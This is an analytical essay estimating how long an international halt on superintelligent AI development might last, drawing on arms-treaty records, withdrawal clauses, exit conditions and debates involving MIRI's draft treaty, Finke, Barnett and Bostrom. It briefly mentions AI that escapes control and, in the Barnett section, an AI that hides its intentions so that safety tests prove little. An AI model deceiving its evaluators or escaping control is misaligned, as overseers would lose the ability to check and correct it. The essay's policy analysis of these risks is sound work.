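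The rule has a decent record. According to Ord, Gott tested it on the 44 Broadway plays running on one day in 1993. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within the ranges he had given with 95% confidence. But the ranges are enormous. For the musical *Cats*, the range ran from another 100 days to another 415 years, and Caves remarks that anybody could have written down a range that wide without analysis.

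Gott's rule can't be applied to a halt that hasn't begun, because the halt has no age. For a halt one month old, it gives an even chance of failure within the next month, which nobody who had read the treaty would believe. For a ten-year-old halt, its estimate happens to be close to the US–China average, which gives a 26% chance of another thirty years. But by then people would know far more than the halt's age, such as whether inspectors were still getting into the data centres. In the spring of 2001 the ABM Treaty was 28 years old, and the rule would have given it about a 93% chance of lasting another two years. But anyone following the news knew that the new American president had campaigned on missile defence, and the treaty had ended by June 2002.

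Laplace's rule of succession is more useful when a record contains no failures. After *n* successes in a row, it gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of failure on the next trial. The four near-universal weapons bans have lasted a combined 166 treaty-years, and none has legally ended, so the rule gives 1/168, or 0.6% a year. That is close to the 0.5% the arms control estimate used for these bans.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970

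Few people in 1970 would have expected this treaty to succeed. The Belfer Center quotes President Kennedy's 1963 warning that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. The treaty's term was only 25 years. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that it had no effective verification and that France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes had stayed out. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than in many forecasts from the 1950s to the 1970s, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences.

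The method above, with the rates for a near-universal treaty, would have given the Non-Proliferation Treaty a 41% chance of lasting its initial 25 years and a 17% chance of still being in force now. The treaty has done better than forecast, but 17% isn't low enough to reject the method. Leaving out the technical term raises the 17% to 28%, but that term has a nuclear counterpart, since gas centrifuges made it easier to enrich uranium in a small, hidden plant.

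That test was generous, because the treaty's own 57 years are part of the evidence behind the rates. A forecaster in 1970 would have had much less evidence. By then two of the eight limits between rivals, the Washington treaty and the nuclear test moratorium, had ended after a total of 16 years. That is a failure rate of 12% a year, which would have given the Non-Proliferation Treaty about one chance in a thousand of lasting until today. The forecaster would have chosen the wrong reference class. Someone forecasting an AI halt in 2026 could be making the same mistake, and their estimate could be too short or too long.

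Whether the treaty has survived also depends on what counts as survival. Its members can no longer agree on much. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) describes how their conference in May deadlocked over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022. More importantly, an AI halt would have to stop every new entrant, including countries that never signed. By that standard, the nuclear treaty failed after four years, when India, which wasn't a member, tested a bomb in 1974. Under the method, the treaty would have had almost a nine-in-ten chance of lasting longer than four years.

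### The ABM Treaty in 1972

With the rates for an agreement between rivals, the method would have given the ABM Treaty a 50% chance of lasting 14 years and a 24% chance of lasting the 29.7 years it did. The treaty again outlived the median forecast, by a factor of two, but not by enough to be very surprising.

This test isn't independent either, but the ABM Treaty affects the result less. Counted separately, the eight limits between rivals ended at a rate of 5.7% a year, or 6.3% without the ABM Treaty. The estimate rounds the 5.7% down to 5% to allow for other ways of counting.

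Those eight limits together test the method better than one does. By its estimates, about five of them should have passed their tenth year, and seven did. About two should have passed their thirtieth, and one did. With eight cases, neither difference means much, but both fit the earlier finding that arms treaties tend to hold through their first term and then run into trouble. If a halt followed that pattern, 62% would be too low for ten years and 24% a bit too high for thirty. Plan A needs eleven years, so its estimate, now 59%, would rise the most.

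### Other people's forecasts

Published forecasts of how long a halt would last are rare, and the best known one combines that question with whether governments would impose a halt at all. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett, who was arguing against an indefinite halt, estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Dividing this range by the chance that the restrictions last ten years gives the chance that they are adopted. With the 62% for a US–China agreement, Barnett's range implies a 16% to 81% chance that governments impose such restrictions.

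So Barnett's figure is compatible with the estimate here, but almost any figure would be. Someone who thought a halt was very likely to start and quite likely to collapse could give the same answer as someone who thought it was unlikely to start but likely to last. His definition is also broader, because very strict licensing could delay AI by ten years without anyone calling it a halt.

Plan A's judgement that a complete stop would plausibly collapse within a decade or so is closer to a forecast of duration. If it means an even chance of collapse by the tenth year, it is somewhat more pessimistic than the 62% chance of lasting that long estimated here, and well within the range between the middle and high columns. Astral Codex Ten's view that an agreement left idle for fifty years would probably fall apart is consistent with this method, which puts the chance of that at 89%.

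Gan's model is much more pessimistic. In its main version, cooperating on a 36-month pause stops being worthwhile in month 19, whereas the method gives a US–China agreement an 87% chance of lasting all 36 months. Part of the gap comes from Gan's assumption that compute keeps doubling, and the rest comes from governments' tendency to stay in treaties that no longer suit them. It is hard to say whether they would be as slow to leave with superintelligence at stake, and Gan's model is a reason to take the high column seriously.

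At the other extreme, Caplan gives a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years. If a world power already exists, the method gives a halt under it about a 1% chance of lasting that long, and nearly all of that chance comes from the low column. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Caplan's government could change its AI policy and still count toward his 5%.

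### The inputs that matter most

The table changes one input at a time for the US–China agreement and leaves the other at its middle value.

| Input changed | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 19% | 4% |
| Abandonment at 2% | 78% | 35% | 11% |
| Abandonment at 8% | 43% | 6% | 0.5% |
| No technical progress | 67% | 30% | 14% |
| Technical progress adds 0.4 points a year | 55% | 5% | 0.1% |

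For a ten-year halt, varying the abandonment rate across its range changes the result by 35 percentage points, compared with 12 for technical progress. The technical part grows with the square of time, so it equals the abandonment part at year thirty and is larger after that. Politics is therefore the main concern for a short halt, while chips and research matter at least as much for a long one.

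The 4% abandonment rate comes from giving limits between rivals three times the weight of near-universal bans. Equal weights would raise the thirty-year figure from 19% to 28%, and ignoring the bans would lower it to 14%. Historians can't settle the weights by counting more treaties, because the right weights depend on how dangerous the two governments would believe superintelligence to be.

Any estimate of the chance that a halt will last a century depends almost entirely on the weight given to the low column, and that weight is a hunch about whether very low failure rates are possible. A US–China agreement has a 3% chance of lasting that long if the low column gets a quarter of the weight, and a 1.4% chance if it gets a tenth. For a single power, the same change lowers the chance from 19% to 7%.

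## Terms that lengthen a halt, and the risk of one that cannot be ended

The drafters of an agreement can decide whether it expires, who may leave it and who may lift it, though not how much governments will fear superintelligence in thirty years. Several of these choices would change the estimated 4% yearly rate at which the US and China would abandon a halt. Some terms that make a halt last longer would also make it harder to end once people know how to build superintelligence safely.

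### Whether to set an end date

Of the eight arms limits between rivals, four (the ABM, INF, CFE and Open Skies treaties) had no end date. They lasted a combined 95 years, ending at a rate of 4.2% a year. The Washington treaty, START I and New START each had a fixed or minimum term. They lasted a combined 43 years, ending at a rate of 6.9% a year. With only seven cases, the difference could easily be chance.

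It may also reflect the circumstances in which governments choose a fixed term. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, which tested a random sample of international agreements, found that states set an end date more often when they are less sure about the future. A government that expects its interests to change might not sign without an end date. Few subjects are as uncertain as AI, so the US or China may well insist on a fixed term.

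An end date can shorten a halt, because both governments must act to extend it. Two of the eight limits expired. If neither would have ended without an end date, the rate at which limits between rivals end would be a quarter lower. Lowering the halt's rate of ending in the same proportion, from 4% to 3%, would raise its chance of lasting thirty years from 19% to 26%. The true gain is probably smaller, since governments that didn't replace New START might have left it anyway.

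The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty compromised by signing up for 25 years and then, in 1995, extending the treaty indefinitely. By then, most had organised their energy and defence policies around not having nuclear weapons. A halt with a five-year first term would come up for renewal long before its members had adjusted their policies to it.

### Whether members may leave

Most treaties let their members withdraw. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that a country that expects others to outvote it will join only if it has a right to leave. They examined 264 international organisations founded between 1944 and 2014. Of those that decide unanimously, 41% had a withdrawal clause, compared with 57% of those that decide by majority and 77% of those that give some members more votes than others. This is a correlation, and they don't claim that the voting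 rule causes the clause.

In MIRI's draft, the US and China could each veto any decision, so they would have less need for a right to leave. By this reasoning, the other members would be the ones to demand that right, because they would have no veto and at first no vote.

Daßler and colleagues also suggest that withdrawal clauses make departures more likely in the long run, because leaving lawfully damages a state's reputation less than breaking a treaty does. They think the European Union's clause probably made Brexit easier, but they don't test the general claim. If they are right, a withdrawal clause makes a halt easier to start and more likely to fail in any given year.

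However, making exit quick doesn't necessarily attract members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with longer notice periods, although few agreements had them. A long notice period delays a government's own exit, but it also protects that government from another member's sudden departure. States also preferred the types of clause they had signed before, perhaps because their lawyers already knew them.

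*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) compared 86 agreements. According to Peacock and colleagues' summary, notice periods tend to be longer where members have a strong incentive to cheat. Members of a halt on AI would have a very strong incentive to cheat.

Finke nevertheless recommends a notice period of only four months, which is at the 28th percentile of those 86 agreements. Finke fears that, after NATO's members and China have signed, a country that hasn't signed could buy enough chips to match them and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would need to be free to respond by then. If there were no such country, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether.

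MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice because MIRI worries more about a member that leaves in order to race. If that member gave notice before it started preparing, twelve months would be at least as long as the response window in Gan's model. But a government can prepare in secret before it gives notice, as the Soviet Union did before it resumed nuclear tests in 1961.

A great power that has given notice of leaving a treaty seldom changes its mind. The US gave six months' notice before leaving both the ABM and the INF treaties, and left on schedule. North Korea is a partial exception, since it began talks with the US during its notice period in 1993 and put off leaving for almost ten years. A notice period would therefore do more to give the other party time to react than to lower the abandonment rate.

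### The form of the agreement and its members

American treaties approved by the Senate have lasted longer than executive agreements, but Nyarko argues that this is because the vote mostly reveals an existing commitment. The vote doesn't bind later presidents, who left the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties without asking the Senate, though it had approved all three.

Congress could make it harder for a new president to end the halt. In December 2023 it passed a law forbidding any president to leave NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress. New presidents account for about 1.7 points of the halt's 4% yearly risk of ending. If a similar law halved their share, the risk would fall to about 3.2% a year, and the chance of the halt lasting thirty years would rise from 19% to 25%. The halving is a guess, a court might not enforce such a law against a president, and China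 has no equivalent safeguard.

How long a halt lasts depends less on how many countries join than on how many could end it by leaving. If the US and China each have a 2% chance of leaving every year, the combined chance is about 4% a year. A third country equally close to the frontier and equally likely to leave would raise it to about 6%, and lower the chance of the halt lasting thirty years to about 11%. Excluding that country would be worse, because it could carry on developing advanced AI. Drafters can do little about this except act before a third country catches up.

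Drafters can decide how many countries vote. MIRI's draft gives the decisions to a very small council so that it can change the rules quickly. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanied a book on the dangers of superintelligence. It had a council of fifteen that decided most matters by majority, so the other members could have outvoted China on inspecting its data centres. Majority voting would make inspections harder to block, but it might also give China a reason to leave.

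A body with several functions might last longer than a narrow one, though Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's evidence for this is thin. A halt agreement could also cover AI incidents, military uses of AI and help for displaced workers. Governments would then lose more by leaving, but they would have more to quarrel about. The body might also continue after the halt ended, as the whaling commission did after Japan resumed commercial whaling. None of this is a good reason to change any failure rate.

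Sharing benefits with members who comply has a clearer effect on smaller countries. Under the treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It, only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A country that can't make such chips would have a good reason to join and stay. That would lower the risk of an outsider catching up, though the US–China estimate already assumes the two countries can prevent this. Sharing benefits would do less to keep the US and China in the treaty, because they have most of the chips. Gan's model suggests that shared safety research or cheaper monitoring would be more useful for them.

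### How the parties would know that a halt had done its job

None of the eight treaty regimes that Finke surveyed has conditions for ending once its purpose is achieved, though all of them set out how a member can leave or when a term runs out. The eight are five of the arms treaties already discussed, the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, the Paris climate agreement, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol.

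Most of the eight could do without such conditions, because nobody expects a time when germ warfare becomes safe. A halt on AI that is meant as a bridge does need them. Finke proposes judging any condition for loosening it by four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: it should be met only when somebody has actually dealt with the risks, even if companies spend heavily on meeting it.
- *Verifiability*: everyone should be able to tell whether it has been met.
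- *Preservation of sovereignty*: governments should keep enough freedom that they don't feel driven to cheat.
- *Precedent*: something similar should have worked before.

Finke ranks accuracy highest, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and rates seven options:

| What would loosen or end the halt | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition written down | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
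| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

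Anyone who wanted the halt to continue could stage an AI incident. If the halt could end only once a particular country joined a global project, that country could prolong it by staying out. Progress in safety is the only option with high accuracy, but nobody can yet say how much progress would be enough. An expert council could decide, though governments might not accept its judgement. Finke also considers a list of technical problems for researchers to solve, such as explaining all of an AI's outputs by the concepts it has learned, but doesn't recommend any as sufficient.

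Finke therefore recommends putting off the decision. The parties would impose the limits at once for five years and set up a new organisation to propose conditions for loosening them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

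Finke's proposal is modeled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members first agreed to study the ozone layer, then set binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would set limits first and settle the remaining questions later, because AI is developing much faster than the ozone hole did.

This plan's weakness is that disagreement ends the halt. A government that wanted to race would only have to reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Suppose the parties could keep extending for two years at a time and alignment took eleven years. They would have to agree in years five, seven and nine. If they had a 90% chance of agreeing each time, the halt would have a 73% chance of surviving all three decisions, before counting other ways it could fail.

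### What MIRI's draft says about leaving and ending

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has the opposite default, with no end date and a halt that continues unless somebody acts. A member may withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in danger, wording that comes from older arms treaties. The draft's other terms for withdrawal have little precedent. During the twelve months of notice, the departing country would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. After it left, the remaining members could still attack its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

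These terms might deter a small country, but if the US or China wanted to leave a halt to build stronger AI, it wouldn't give up its chips. It would break the agreement instead, and its rival wouldn't get the year's warning. The drafters acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea. They mention stronger measures that they left out, including switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips, and locks that stop a chip from working unless several countries keep approving it. Such devices could lower the abandonment rate more than any legal clause, because a government would gain little by leaving. But both sides would have to trust that the locks worked.

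The draft's articles don't say when the halt should end. In the accompanying discussion, Scher and colleagues suggest four possible conditions: a field of alignment research with years of successes, a consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Governments might add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. Members would meet every three years to review the agreement, but only the Executive Council could amend it, and only by consensus. Either the US or China could therefore keep the halt in place forever by voting against any amendment to end it.

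The earlier draft went further by letting any single member block an amendment to the ban on superintelligence itself, though a majority of its council could raise the limit on training.

Some supporters of Plan A complain that MIRI has no exit plan. They say its restrictions would slow the alignment research that is supposed to end the halt, because researchers learn a lot from experiments on more capable models. They also report that such agreements often break down in their wargames, so they want to use the time well. Defenders of MIRI's approach reply that the council could approve particular experiments, and that people will be better able to choose the conditions after twenty more years of research. But if the council approved more capable systems whenever there was a good case that they were safe, MIRI's halt would begin to resemble Plan A.

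### Barnett's fear of an indefinite halt

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a halt might never end. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, or regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it, much as American regulators have done with new nuclear plants. They could also extend a temporary halt. Germany suspended its oldest reactors in 2011 for what was supposed to be three months, and never restarted them.

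Barnett thinks a halt would naturally be extended, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is safe. If the main worry is that a system might hide its intentions, passing a test proves little, and proving safety might take decades or even centuries. In the meantime, people with other motives, such as protecting jobs, would come to rely on the halt. Lifting it would also become more frightening the longer it lasted. If chips had kept improving, developers could use years of accumulated computing power at once, and AI might make a large advance almost overnight.

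Barnett argues that a halt lasting generations would need more and more enforcement. Governments can't even stop countries from becoming tax havens, and the reward for breaking a halt would be much larger. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so a ban that made chips ten times as expensive would delay advanced AI by only about a decade. The human brain runs on about 12 watts, which suggests that human-level AI could eventually run on a cheap device. To stop everyone from building one, the world would probably need a single government that watched its citizens closely. After a few centuries under that government, people might regard the lack of progress as normal.

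Barnett's argument is much stronger for a halt under a single world power than for one between the US and China. Suppose researchers solve alignment in the twentieth year of a US–China halt, but the two governments can't agree to lift it. On the middle estimates, the halt's yearly failure rate would by then be 6% and rising, so it would have an even chance of collapsing within eleven years. It would probably collapse sooner, since both governments would have less to fear from racing once alignment was solved. Under a world power with the lowest estimated failure rate, 0.3% a year, the same unnecessary halt would have an even chance of lasting another 230 years.

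### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

Even a delay of eleven years would do harm, because more than 60 million people die each year, many from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive today, leaving future generations aside. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

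Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence that went well would raise that to 1,400 by ending ageing. That is about how long they would live if their risk of death stayed at that of a healthy young adult. If *p* is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone, building it gives people a longer expected life than never building it whenever (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *p* below 97%.

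This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Waiting can be better than either if safety research lowers the risk. A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose 1% of the people alive today die during each year of waiting, and research removes a share *s* of the remaining risk. Another year of waiting helps them as long as

*s* × *p* > 0.01 × (1 − *p*)

The left side is the catastrophe they avoid by waiting, and the right side is the chance that they die before a superintelligence that would have saved them. Waiting stops being worthwhile when *p* has fallen to 0.01/(*s* + 0.01). If the risk starts at 50%, the results are:

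| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk at which to stop waiting | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 8 |
| 10% | 9% | 16 |
| 2% | 33% | 20 |
| 1% | 50% | 0 |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, because people die faster than the danger shrinks. In the last two rows, a small change in the speed of research reduces the halt from twenty years to zero. Two of the waits are longer than the 14 years that a US–China halt has an even chance of lasting.

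Bostrom's own models also include other factors, such as quality of life before and after superintelligence. Under many assumptions, the best course in these models is to move quickly until superintelligence is within reach, then pause briefly before using it fully. This timing is closer to Plan A than to MIRI's early stop, though Plan A's five-year halt might be longer than Bostrom would want. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

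### What those who want a long halt reply

How long a halt could be justified depends largely on whose interests count. In a paper written two decades earlier, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that a delay of more than ten million years could be worth it if it lowered the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point. Barnett rejects that reasoning because it assumes that the value of the future grows in proportion to the number of people in it, that replacing everyone alive today would be no great loss, and that a civilisation delayed by a million years would be just as good.

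Scher and colleagues argue more simply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that leaders can shorten a long halt but can't undo the loss of control over a superintelligence. A five-year halt might greatly lower the risk and still be too short. Their draft still allows narrow AI, so some of the cures Bostrom hopes for could arrive during the halt, though nobody knows how many.

They accept that governments could abuse the powers needed to enforce a halt, but think the alternative is worse. They say that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Critics of Barnett's essay added that most governments would drop a halt before accepting a global police state. That is a fair answer to the fear of tyranny, but it implies that the halt would fail.

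### Leaving alone and ending together

Drafters can often make it harder for one country to leave a halt alone, which would restart the race, without making it harder for two countries to lift it together, slowly and under inspection. Chip locks that open only with both governments' approval would stop either from racing alone, and the two could release them together in a day. Destroying the chips and factories would also prevent this, but it would delay the benefits of safe AI once the halt ended. Inspections help both to enforce a halt and to lift it gradually, because inspectors who can confirm that a data centre obeys a low limit could later confirm that it obeys a higher one.

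Restrictions on research keep dangerous AI out of reach for longer, but they may also delay the alignment solution that would end the halt. Suppose that without restrictions, the halt has a 6% chance of failing each year and researchers have a 5% chance of solving alignment. The solution then comes first 45% of the time (5/11). If restrictions lower those chances to 4% and 3%, it comes first 43% of the time (3/7), so the halt lasts longer without improving the odds. Exempting alignment research could avoid some of this delay, but the same experiment can often advance both alignment and dangerous AI.

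A veto over lifting the halt stops one government from declaring it over too early, but it also lets the other hold out for concessions on trade or Taiwan. A government that is convinced AI is now safe but can't get its partner to agree may withdraw, and the halt would then end in a race instead of as planned.

The parties could reduce that danger by raising the limit on training in small steps, as both Finke and Plan A propose. Each step is easier to agree on than removing the limit all at once, and the parties can stop if something goes wrong. They could also agree in advance that neither may veto the next step once a joint scientific panel has found it safe. Both governments would then have a reason to stay in the agreement and wait for the panel's verdict, though they would also have a strong incentive to fight over who sits on the panel.
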